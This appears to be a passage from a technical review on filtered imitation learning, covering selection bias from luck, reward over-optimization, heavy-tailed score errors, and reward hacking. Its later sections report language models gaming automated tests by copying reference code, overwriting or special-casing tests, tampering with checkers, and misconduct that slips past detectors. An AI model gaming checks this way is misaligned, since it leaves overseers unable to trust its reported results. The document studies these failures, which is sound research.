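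They compared it with percentile behavior cloning, which keeps the attempts with the highest total reward. The table gives scores for two simulated walking robots and for a four-legged robot in three mazes (higher is better). As the policy changes, the method in the last column updates its value estimates and filters again.

| Task | Clone everything | Clone the best attempts | Filter steps | Filter steps repeatedly |
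|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 26.2 | 61.8 | 55.0 | not tested |
| One-legged hopper | 23.2 | 77.0 | 94.6 | not tested |
| Small maze | 60.3 | 57.3 | 91.0 | 96.7 |
| Medium maze | 0.3 | 0.7 | 13.3 | 60.0 |
| Large maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 4.0 |

Selecting whole attempts was enough for the walker but achieved almost nothing in the medium maze. Recombination probably explains the difference, although the experiment didn't test this directly. Selecting steps wasn't enough by itself, since a repeated version with exponential weights instead of a cutoff scored only 0.3 in the medium maze. The results average three runs and use the best of four settings for each method, chosen by running the policies.

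Brandfonbrener and colleagues list safety as a benefit, because the method encourages only actions that are already in the data. This is true of each step, but a series of individually safe actions can be unsafe. They can also prove little about the situations that the new policy reaches. Their theorem gives a minimum improvement in reward by subtracting an allowance for unfamiliar situations from the estimated gain from filtering. With the discount factor from their experiments and q = 0.1, the allowance is about 178 times the largest advantage of any action (the amount by which an action's value exceeds the average for its situation), while the estimated gain can't be more than about one such advantage. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee any improvement at the settings they used, although they say the bound is probably far too pessimistic.

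Researchers have since applied selection on steps to large robot models. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) train a model from the company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They label each action and train on all of them, rather than discarding the worse ones. A separate network estimates how long the robot still needs to finish the task, and from this they calculate the action's advantage. If the advantage is above a threshold, they put the text "Advantage: positive" before the action, and otherwise "Advantage: negative." When the robot is in use, they prompt the model with the positive label. With ideal training, this gives the same choice of actions as cloning only the positive ones, but the model can also learn from the others.

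They set the threshold for each task so that about 30 percent of the demonstrations count as positive in early training, and about 40 percent of the robot's own attempts do later. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the robot was reliable but slow, they lowered the share to 10 percent. If a tenth of the actions were positive in every situation, this would allow 3.32 bits per decision. At one decision per second, a robot with 200 seconds to fold a shirt could then accumulate 664 bits. The true figure is probably much lower, because neighboring decisions are related and the labels partly reflect chance.

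The model completed more than twice as many espresso and mixed-laundry tasks per hour as a version trained without data from the robot's own attempts, and failed about half as often. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, since the better model also had new data and human corrections, which always counted as positive. In a shirt-folding comparison that kept the data the same and changed only the method, exponential weighting by advantage reached a reasonable success rate, but the robot worked more slowly and finished far fewer shirts per hour than with the labels.

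Selecting individual steps can also remove a specific habit. In one test, the robot often folded a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, it folded the shirt correctly 97 percent of the time. The same procedure would remove a harmless habit just as efficiently if the measure of success counted it as a mistake.

After training, the researchers can select more strongly by amplifying the difference between the model's behavior with and without the positive label. They found that strong amplification pushed the robot toward the edge of the behavior it had learned and could make its movements too aggressive, so they relied mainly on the threshold and used only moderate amplification.

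## Does an outcome filter pick out skill or luck?

Suppose a task offers a safe action that always pays 1 and a risky action that pays 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise pays nothing. The safe action is better because the risky one pays 0.6 on average. Demonstrators choose each action half the time and earn an average of 0.8. A developer keeps only the attempts that paid more than 1, which are the 10 percent in which the risky action succeeded. A policy trained to imitate these attempts always takes the risky action. It earns an average of 0.6, less than the demonstrators, although every attempt it learned from earned 3.

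Keeping the top tenth of attempts applies 3.32 bits of selection to the data, but only 1 bit changes the clone's actions. That bit comes from raising the share of attempts that are gambles from half to all, since the clone can copy the decision to gamble. The other 2.32 bits come from raising the share of gambles that win from a fifth to all, but the clone can't copy the wins.

The lower bound in the second section still holds, and the filter doubled the chance of a reward above 1, from 10 to 20 percent. But the developer wanted a high average reward, which is a different goal from passing the threshold. The next table varies the keep fraction, choosing at random among attempts with the same reward.

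| Attempts kept | Average in the kept data | How often the clone gambles | Clone's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 60% | 1.33 | 17% | 0.93 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 50% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 3.00 | 100% | 0.60 |

A mild filter helps because it mostly removes losing gambles, but a strict one also removes the safe attempts. A developer who looked only at the kept data would see steady improvement from each row of the table to the next.

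The same thing happens whenever chance affects the score. By Bayes' rule, the kept data change the odds of each chance outcome:

chance in the kept data = real chance × P(pass | action, outcome) / P(pass | action)

For the gamble's winning outcome, this gives a probability of 0.2 × 1/0.2 = 1. Good outcomes are more likely in the kept data than in the real environment, so a policy cloned from the data won't reproduce the results recorded there.

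### Learning from high returns in random environments

Researchers have mostly studied this problem in return-conditioned models such as Decision Transformer, where asking for a high return is much like cloning the attempts that earned one. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) prove in *You Can't Count on Luck* that such a model reliably reaches a target only if selecting for that target leaves the odds of the environment's responses unchanged. In the gambling example, selecting for a return of 3 changes those odds.

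How much randomness does it take to cause trouble? Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, bound the gap between the return a developer asks for and the average return the policy gets. With unlimited data, the gap is at most

ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

where ε is the chance that the environment departs from its usual response at any step, α is the share of attempts that reached the target, and H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. If ε is one in 1,000, H is 10 and a tenth of the attempts reached the target, the policy could fall short by 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only 1 percent of attempts reached it, the bound exceeds 10 and guarantees nothing. The 1/α term plays the same role as 1/q for a filter, and they derive essentially the same results for cloning the top fraction.

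One of their examples shows that the loss can be large even when the environment is nearly predictable. One action always gives a reward of 0.99, and the other gives 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. A model asked for a return of 1 always picks the second action and gets 0.01 on average. Their experiments used tasks without random dynamics, so they don't test this result.

Paster and colleagues tested this on three tasks that involve chance. They built their own because, they point out, most standard benchmarks for offline learning are deterministic or nearly so, which hides the problem. The first task was a gambling game with one safe action that always gave a reward of 1. The second was a version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, where the agent received a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. The third was Connect Four against an opponent that left the rightmost column alone with 20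 percent probability. Some of the recorded players always dropped their pieces in that column, presumably winning when the opponent failed to block.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are the best averages each method reached over three training runs, and the highest return any policy could earn was 1. ESPER, the paper's own method, labels each attempt with an estimated average return instead of the return it happened to get. In the game 2048, increasing the data from 5 percent to all 5 million frames didn't improve the return-conditioned model. In Connect Four, ESPER reached 0.99, but the paper lists Decision Transformer's return as 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in a table, so the size of ESPER's lead is unclear.

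We can therefore learn little about luck from results on the usual benchmarks. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) give more weight to attempts with high realized returns, because a hard filter would discard most of the data. Their full method improved two return-conditioned learners by 18 and 8 percent on simulated movement tasks, where high returns come mostly from skill. Where returns depend on chance, as in a casino, the same weighting would favor lucky gambles.

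*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that if success is pass/fail and passing is all the developer cares about, perfectly cloning the successful attempts never lowers the success rate, even in a random environment. The harm from filtering comes from replacing a graded return with a threshold. Russo illustrates this with 100 slot machines. One pays about 0.9 nearly every time, and the other 99 average 0.5 but tend to pay close to either 0 or 1. As the threshold rises, the filter at first selects the good machine increasingly often and beats weighting by return. Past some point it mostly selects the volatile machines, and the clone does worse than the original policy.

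Russo also notes that writing text involves no luck of this kind, since each word is just added to the ones before it. A language model filtered by a fixed answer checker is therefore safe from this failure. It can still affect the company's clerks, because customers' moods vary and a customer's reply can change the course of a chat.

### Keeping a fixed percentage optimizes a quantile

Repeating the filter makes its bias toward gambles easier to see. The cross-entropy method, an optimization procedure, samples a batch of candidate solutions, keeps a fixed percentage with the highest scores, refits its sampling distribution to them and repeats. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) shows that when scores are noisy, the method optimizes a quantile of the score instead of its mean. *Follow the Winners* (2026) adapts the method to deep reinforcement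 learning.

Keeping the top 10 percent, for example, favors the action with the highest 90th percentile. In the gambling example, that is the risky action, at 3 compared with 1 for the safe one. Keeping the top half favors the action with the highest median, which is the safe one, at 1 compared with 0. The favored action changes when the filter keeps 20 percent, which is the gamble's chance of winning. If it keeps less than that, repeated filtering ends with everyone gambling, and if it keeps more, gambling dies out.

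Goschin, Littman and Ackley (2011) had already shown this with a dice game in *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*. A player rolls a die as often as they like and adds up the points, but a 4 ends the game and wipes out the score. On average, another roll adds 17/6 points and loses a sixth of the current total, so stopping at about 17 gives the best average score. The researchers had strategies that stopped at 10, 16 or 22 points compete in populations of 100 over 1,000 generations.

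Keeping the top 10 percent consistently led to the strategy that stops at 22, and keeping the top 50 percent led to the one that stops at 10. Selecting in proportion to score strongly favored the one that stops at 16, which has the highest average score of the three. The paper proves that, in an infinite population without mutation, proportional selection always ends with the option that has the highest mean. Best-of-n selection, which the paper calls tournament selection, may never settle on one option. It rewards outscoring the current competition, and it is possible for A to usually beat B, B to usually beat C, and C to usually beat A.

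### How much of the selected gain is error

Chance also wastes selection when no option is riskier than another. Write each score as a true value plus an independent error, where the true value is the average score that a way of acting would earn. If both are normally distributed, an attempt that scores one point above average has a true value above average by only a fraction of a point. That fraction is also the share of the selected gain that is real:

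real share of the gain = variance of true values / variance of scores

If luck accounts for half of the variance in a score, it also accounts for half of the gain from selecting on that score. In the earlier calculation, the company's top tenth of chats averaged about 9.5, against 6 for all chats. If half of the variance in those ratings is luck, a clone of the top chats would average only about 7.8.

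In this case luck weakens the filter but doesn't make it harmful. The filter does harm when some ways of acting have more variable results than others. Suppose two styles of service are equally common. One averages 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and the other averages 5.5 with a standard deviation of 3. About 93 percent of the chats in the top tenth come from the second style, so a clone trained on those chats would do worse than the clerks as a group.

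Averaging m attempts by the same person reduces the variance of the error to 1/m of its value for one attempt. If error accounts for half of the variance in one attempt, it accounts for 1/(m+1) of the variance in the average, or under 5 percent with 20 attempts. The table uses the figures from the previous section, where the standard deviation is 1 point for clerks' long-run averages and 2 points for single chats. The company keeps the best fifth of its clerks.

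| Chats per clerk | Gain in recorded average | Real gain | Share of the gain that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 0.70 | 75% |
| 4 | 1.85 | 1.06 | 43% |
| 20 | 1.50 | 1.31 | 13% |
| 100 | 1.42 | 1.38 | 3% |

The recorded gain shrinks as the record gets longer, while the real gain grows.

The stricter the filter, though, the more attempts it has to average over. Suppose half of the people in the gambling example always gamble and half never do, and each makes 20 attempts. About 9 percent of the gamblers would still beat the safe players by averaging more than 1, so a filter that kept the best 4 percent of people would keep only gamblers. With 100 attempts each, fewer than one gambler in 1,000 would beat the safe players.

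### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to filter on estimated expected value instead of the actual outcome. In the gambling example, a developer who knew that the risky action has an average return of 0.6 would keep the safe attempts, and the clone would get a return of 1. ESPER approximates this by sorting attempts into groups. It trains the grouping so that knowing an attempt's group doesn't help a second network predict how the environment will respond, then assigns each attempt its group's average return. Paster and colleagues note that the method needs a decent model of the environment, that its training is sensitive to settings, and that different runs can produce different groups. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) similarly conditions only on what actions can control. It outperformed return conditioning in highly random environments but still couldn't join the good parts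 of separate attempts.

A strict filter on estimated values can select actions whose values happen to be overestimated. If the developer estimates each action's value separately, the filter becomes a step filter and adds the extra optimization described in the previous section.

Averaging needs no model but requires many attempts by people whose habits stay the same. Goschin and colleagues add that repeating measurements takes more resources and never removes the noise completely.

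Linear weighting needs neither a model nor repeated attempts. In the gambling example, it reduces gambling from 50 to 37.5 percent and raises the clone's average from 0.80 to 0.85. The weighted data average 1.75, so only 0.05 of the apparent gain of 0.95 is real, and the rest is luck. The method requires nonnegative scores and can improve the clone very slowly. In one of Russo's examples, two levers succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, and one round of selection closes only 1 percent of the gap between choosing at random and always choosing the better lever.

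*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) proves that repeatedly weighting actions by their expected return never lowers the average return and, under mild conditions, converges to the best policy that uses only actions from the original data. For Russo's two levers, it would take about 230 rounds to reach a policy that chooses the better one 99 percent of the time. In practice, each round needs fresh attempts or new estimates.

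Exponential weighting of actual outcomes lacks this protection. At β = 1, it raises gambling from 50 to 64 percent, while a reinforcement learner with the matching KL penalty would lower it to 40 percent. The exact identity in the second section applies to whole attempts, including chance events that no policy can change. The learner weights each action by the exponential of its average score, whereas cloning uses the average of the exponential, which is larger for an action with more variable results.

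### Why selected luck can be dangerous

A filter on outcomes favors people who took risks that happened to turn out well. This can make a harm more common even if the score counts it, unlike the earlier examples, where the harms were hidden from the score. Suppose clerks skip the identity check in 10 percent of chats. Customers like the speed, so an honest customer gives a passing rating 30 percent of the time after a skipped check and 10 percent of the time otherwise. In 1 percent of chats with a skipped check, the person is a thief who empties the account, and the company marks that chat as a failure.

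The filter removes every chat that ended in theft, but about 25 percent of the chats it keeps contain a skipped check, so the clone skips the check two and a half times as often as the clerks did. Thefts rise from one in 1,000 chats to about one in 400. An auditor who read all the kept chats would find only skipped checks that did no harm. Judging clerks by their averages wouldn't solve this either, because a clerk who skipped the check in 20 chats would have an 82 percent chance of a record with no thefts.

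Chance can also make the clone exceed the density cap. In the kept data, no attempt is more than 1/q times as likely as it was before filtering. The clone inherits this cap if all attempts begin in the same situation and involve only one decision, or if actions have predictable results, but it may not if chance intervenes between decisions.

For example, suppose one customer in 100 becomes furious for reasons the clerk can't control. Furious customers give a passing rating in only one chat in 1,000, when the clerk promises a payment that the company never authorized. About half of the other chats pass, so the filter keeps about half of all chats and makes each kept chat about twice as likely. But every kept chat with a furious customer contains the promise, so a perfect clone would make that promise to every furious customer. The promise would then appear in one chat in 100 instead of one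 in 100,000, a thousandfold increase from a filter that applies about 1 bit.

A real network would have trained on very few such chats and would probably respond much as it does in calmer conversations, so the increase might be much smaller. Its size depends on how the network generalizes, which the keep fraction doesn't determine. The developer could restore a calculable limit by capping the density ratio of the clone's own choices in each situation, including those where the filter left almost no examples.

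## Does filtered imitation learn to game the score?

An outcome filter makes behavior that raises the score more common, even if that behavior defeats the purpose of the task. This is called reward hacking or specification gaming, and it is a well-known problem in reinforcement learning. Filtered imitation should offer fewer opportunities for hacking because a filter can only select from behavior that has already occurred. Experiments with human demonstrations support this. However, language models have learned to hack from filtered data, in one case after researchers had removed every hack from it.

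### Three games with the wrong score

Carey ran an early direct test with recordings of people playing three simulated games. In each game, he ranked the recordings by a score that differed from the performance he wanted.

| Game | Recordings | Score used for ranking | Performance wanted | What the reinforcement learner did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each moment | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
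| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Stay up and travel forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Points without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely |

Carey played the Mountain Car games himself, and he and a student volunteer recorded the Hopper games in about four hours. (His separate counts for the two of them add up to 3,735, not 3,835.) The pinball games came from a public dataset. For each game, he compared a reinforcement learner trained on the flawed score, a policy cloned from all the recordings, and policies cloned from only the top-scoring recordings, using five random seeds. His text says he kept fractions of the recordings from 0.125 to 0.5, but his results figure shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01.

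All three reinforcement learners earned high scores but performed badly by the standard Carey cared about. The filtered clones did better than the reinforcement learners in every game, but they clearly beat the plain clone only in Hopper, and only when Carey kept the top 1 percent. Keeping a larger fraction made little difference there. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the filtered clones did somewhat worse than the plain clone.

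The Hopper result shows that a score can be a good filter but a bad objective. People who leaned further forward also tended to travel further, so ranking by lean picked out the better games. The reinforcement learner wasn't limited to what people did, and it learned to lean in ways that made it fall.

In Mountain Car, the score rose as the filter became stricter, while true performance was below that of the plain clone. Mild gaming could produce this pattern, because a player who lingers on the right-hand hill can outscore one who finishes promptly. But a shortage of data could also explain it, since the top 1 percent of 901 recordings is only nine games.

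The pinball result is harder to interpret. In theory, filtering should have worked best there, because the hidden part of the reward could only be negative, and a filter has a useful guarantee in that case. But the game score showed no clear trend as the filter became stricter, so the clones weren't reliably learning what the filter selected. With the filter at 1 percent, a deep network would have had about four games to learn from. Carey's experiments are therefore good evidence that a filtered clone games a score less than a reinforcement learner does, but weak evidence that filtering on a flawed score beats plain imitation.

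### Over-optimization curves

Larger experiments have measured how the true score changes as selection on a flawed score becomes stronger, using language models instead of human demonstrators and best-of-n instead of a fixed keep fraction. Collecting enough human judgments would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the large model scored higher. They then optimized against a small model, the proxy, and scored the results with the large one.

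The true score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the change in the true score:

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. If the formulas still hold at higher divergences, best-of-n loses its entire gain at four times the KL divergence at which the gain peaked, and reinforcement learning loses it at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it at n = 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10 nats.

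Independent, normally distributed errors would have shrunk the gain but not reversed it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reversal to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better within that data, so a proxy learns to score them higher, even when they are far too long.

Their comparison of methods also limits what a developer can learn from a count of bits. Reinforcement learning needed a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the true score and to degrade it, and it peaked at a higher true score. KL divergence counts every change in behavior, including changes that affect neither score, so two methods with equal bits may have raised the proxy score by very different amounts. Adding a KL penalty had the effect of stopping training earlier but didn't improve the true score at a given divergence, although they caution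 that this result may depend on the training settings.

Better proxies delayed the problem. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, but above that, more data and more parameters both helped. These results compare one model with another, so they don't capture errors that human judges would share with the proxy, such as favoring answers that only look correct. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which their GPT-3 models could not do.

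Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted them when GPT-4's judgments stood in for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse. In the best-of-n experiments of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, noisy preference labels and smaller training sets worsened over-optimization. A suitably tuned, softened version of best-of-n reached the same peak and then stayed nearly level. With some proxies, though, the true score fell from the start.

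Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) made the most recent measurements of how much selection a proxy can support. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, they repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and tested both best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, and exponential weighting.

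They also analyzed a simplified problem in which true scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any given prompt, the average gain from a policy with KL divergence K is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't help, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are best. With p = 1, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises that part of the limit by only about 37 percent.

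In the experiments, the peak gain was nearly linear in √log M for every proxy. For the smallest proxy, trained on clean labels and used with best-of-n, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 57.1 percent for a linear fit in M. A linear fit in log M explained 99.0 percent, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness. The peak gain still grew slowly when random noise reversed about a third of the preference labels.

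These results suggest that a mild filter usually stays on the rising part of the curve. In the simplified problem with p = 1, 600 comparisons could support about 7 nats of selection, whereas keeping the top tenth uses 2.3. But the curves average over many ordinary answers, so they are weak evidence about rare, serious harms.

### Scores with heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that how badly a score can mislead a policy that stays close to the base distribution depends on how often the score makes very large errors. The paper treats the score as the true value plus an error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, as it does for financial returns.

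If the score is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base in KL divergence. When the heavy tail comes from errors in the score, the policy can do this by making a few outputs with enormous errors slightly more common, and its true value may be no better than the base's.

Suppose a score has a 1/t³ chance of being more than t points too high, for every t above 1. A policy raises that chance to 10/t and otherwise behaves as before.

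| Errors made more common | Base probability | New probability | Rise in average score | KL divergence | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 points | 10⁻⁶ | 10% | about 15 | 1.52 bits | 10⁵ |
| Above 1,000 points | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | about 15 | 0.22 bits | 10⁷ |
| Above 1,000,000 points | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0004 bits | 10¹³ |

The average score rises by about 15 points in every row, while the KL divergence falls toward zero. If these outputs are no better than others, true value doesn't change. A KL limit therefore doesn't guarantee that a higher score means better behavior.

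A density cap rules out all three policies. With a cap of ten, errors could raise the average score by at most 1.7 points in this example, even if the policy favored them as much as the cap allows.

A density cap doesn't guarantee any improvement, either. Kwa and colleagues also show that if errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, raising a hard filter's threshold eventually returns the average true value to where it started. A simpler case with one kind of large error shows how this happens. Suppose true quality is normally distributed, the score is usually exact, and one output in 1,000 is of average quality but scores far above all the others.

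| Outputs kept | Share of kept outputs with the error | Gain in true quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1% | 1.74 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 2.43 |
| Top 0.2% | 50% | 1.68 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

The density cap holds at every setting, yet the strictest filter keeps nothing but faulty outputs.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether a real reward model, Starling, gives heavy-tailed scores. Its scores for 16,000 texts from a 7-billion-parameter chat model looked approximately normal. They also searched directly for texts with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring text in 1 percent of its outputs would need a KL divergence of 13.35 nats to raise the average score by about 0.02 points. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it couldn't rule out heavier tails elsewhere.

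Light tails aren't enough for safety, because errors may depend on true quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, a score is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for ordinary ones, so the highest scores go to ordinary outputs with large errors. Even the strictest filter selects outputs no more than one standard deviation above average. They think some dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall, even though reward models seem to have light tails.

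Limiting the range of scores also prevents infinite errors. The company's ratings can't exceed 10, so no error can add a million points to a rating, but the harm that the ratings miss has no limit.

### Language models that learn from passing attempts

Many developers now score language models by running automatic pass-or-fail tests on the models' code. Such a score has no heavy tail, but a model can pass without doing the task, for instance by changing the tests. Whether most passing attempts are hacks depends on how hard the task is to solve honestly. If 20 percent of attempts solve the task and 1 percent hack it, about 5 percent of the passes are hacks. If only 0.1 percent solve it and 1 percent still hack it, about 91 percent of the passes are hacks.

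*Kevin* (2025) reports this problem in training models to write programs for graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program instead of writing a faster one. Its real attempts mostly failed, so probably only the hacks earned a reward. The researchers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model. It still rewrote the easy operations and left the ones worth speeding up, so they added stricter checks. The models were trained with reinforcement learning, but an outcome filter would have kept the same hacks.

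A model trained by imitation may need few examples to learn a hack. In the task from *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model can either solve a number puzzle or tamper with the code that checks the answer. Only two of eight models learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then studied models that first learned by imitating another model's solutions, some of which were hacks. According to the abstract, hacks had an effect even when they made up as little as 1 percent of those solutions. If a tenth of passing attempts are hacks, a detector would have to catch more than 90 percent of the hacks to bring their share below 1 percent.

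Removing hacks from the training data can help. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own successful samples, on mathematics and coding tasks with deliberate loopholes. Discarding the samples that a detector flagged as hacks reduced hacking and improved true performance. The improvement depended on how well the detector separated hacks from real solutions.

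What if the detector were perfect? Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini and short coding problems. Each problem came with several tests, one of which was wrong. A model could pass that test only by writing a special case for it, which counted as a hack. The experiment had four steps:

1. Ask the model for solutions, with an instruction to pass the tests even if this requires special cases. With this instruction, 28 percent of the solutions were hacks.
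2. Sample ten solutions per problem, prefer those without a hack, and discard any hacks that remain. This left 146 examples, which the researchers also checked by hand.
3. Delete the instruction from the examples and train the model on them.
4. Measure how often the model hacks on new problems of the same kind.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the researchers left the instruction in the training examples, hacking decreased, as one would expect from training on honest solutions. So the increase came from combining honest answers with reasoning that the model had produced under pressure to cheat, not from the filter alone.

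The examples included the model's reasoning as well as its final program. The reasoning mentioned the tests in 50 percent of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and noted that a test was wrong in 20 percent. Because the filter checked only the final programs, a model could learn to think about passing the tests, and on new problems this thinking sometimes led to a hack.

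Training other models on the same examples increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. For every model, though, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it. The effect is therefore unlikely to depend solely on a hidden signal that only GPT-4o-mini can detect.

Azarbal and colleagues think this almost certainly doesn't explain hacking by leading models. They confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it. They hadn't trained a model on the programs without the reasoning, which several commenters suggested as the best test of their explanation. One commenter objected to their comparison with a model trained entirely on hacks, which hacked only slightly more. That model was trained with the instruction included, so it may have learned to hack only when told to. In later work, Azarbal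 and coauthors reversed the procedure, generating answers under instructions that discourage misbehavior and training on them with more permissive instructions. The aim is for good behavior to carry over to situations that allow bad behavior.

Filtering with a perfectly accurate label can also fail if the label's definition of hacking is too narrow. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning while removing every response that met its definition of a hack. Hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. A response counted as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and didn't also contain a correct solution. Responses that overwrote the tests and solved the problem therefore stayed in the training data, as did failed attempts at hacking. In one run the researchers examined, these two kinds of response eventually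 made up most of the data left after filtering.

The model had learned to overwrite tests from responses that did so unnecessarily. Discarding the full hacks instead of penalizing them gave the model no negative examples of overwriting. Filtered cloning also lacks negative examples, and it would keep any correct solution that included an unnecessary attempt to cheat.

### Why undetected misconduct becomes more common

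Selecting demonstrations by score makes successful misconduct more common among those that remain. If the developer also discards the misconduct a detector recognizes, the successful kinds it misses still become more common.

Suppose 16 of the clerks' 20 false promises are blunt, such as a refund by Friday, while 4 are so vague that a reviewer reading the chat can't recognize them. The 100 best-rated chats contain 9 blunt promises and 3 vague ones. A reviewer discards the 9 blunt ones from these chats.

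| Chats | Blunt promises | Vague promises | All false promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Best 100 | 9.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Best 100 after review | 0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

The review is worth doing because it reduces false promises from 12 to 3.3 percent. But vague promises are now about eight times as common as they were among the clerks, and a clone trained on these chats would make more false promises overall than a clone trained on all 1,000. If the same reviewer then checked the clone, the reviewer would find no false promises.

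Misconduct that always passes and is never detected has the maximum density ratio, 1/q, where q is now the share of attempts that survive both filters. Catching more of the other kinds of misconduct lowers q a little, which makes the undetected kind slightly more common among the remaining attempts.

Filtering can also leave most of the hacks in the data when detection is partial. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes training data for a 32-billion-parameter model in which half of the coding attempts were hacks, but only a fifth of the hacks were labeled. Discarding the labeled ones would reduce the share of hacks only from 50 to about 44 percent. Its method instead used the labeled examples to find and suppress the parts of training that produced hacking.

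Studying the same records more carefully may not solve the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that if the checker accepts some wrong answers, a developer cannot tell them from correct ones using the training record alone, even if it contains every prompt, response, pass/fail result and change to the model. It also argues that a rising pass rate can hide a growing share of hacks.

The developer needs information that the score and the detector didn't use. A few weeks later, the company could check its 91 remaining chats against its payment records, which would reveal all three vague promises. The same check on a random sample of the clone's own conversations would show whether the clone had learned to make such promises.

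## What changes when a trained model replaces the filtered data?

The limits so far assume a clone that reproduces the filtered data exactly. But the company has only 100 well-rated chats, and its neural network must predict how the clerks would handle every other conversation. Wrong predictions can make the clone exceed the density cap, and an agent that later optimizes against the network can exploit them.

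### Actions that no demonstrator took

Almost every sentence a useful clone writes will be new, so the company can't restrict the network to text in its records. The network will assign some probability to new text that no clerk would write. For such text, the density ratio relative to the clerks is infinite, whatever the keep fraction.

If a share ε of the clone's chats contains such behavior and the rest follow the filtered data, the limit on hidden cost gains a second term:

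expected hidden cost ≤ (1/q) · average cost among the demonstrators + ε · average cost of the new behavior

For false promises with q = 0.1, the first term is $10 per chat, as before. If one chat in 10,000 contains something new that costs the company $1 million, the second term adds $100 per chat. As in Carey's theorem, the records contain no evidence about the second term.

Training hardly discourages this leak. Moving one ten-thousandth of the clone's probability onto behavior that the demonstrators never show raises KL(demonstrators ‖ clone), the divergence that cloning minimizes, by only 0.0001 nats. The same leak makes the reverse divergence, KL(clone ‖ demonstrators), infinite. Theoretical guarantees for cloning often concern KL(demonstrators ‖ clone). *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026), for example, uses such a guarantee to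 bound the divergence of an expert from the clone that its algorithm starts with.

### Less data and more variance

A filter also makes the network's guesses less reliable by leaving it fewer examples. Nguyen and colleagues analyzed this in 2022 for learners that choose actions to reach a requested return. They bounded the expected squared error in the training gradient, the direction in which each training step moves the network, by a sum of three terms:

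C₁ · average of 1/N(r) + C₂ · (average density ratio)/N + C₃ · (total variation from the ideal data)²

N is the number of recorded attempts, N(r) is the number with return r, and the C's are constants. Both averages are over the reweighted data, and the ideal data contain only expert returns. Stricter selection usually shrinks the last term and increases the other two.

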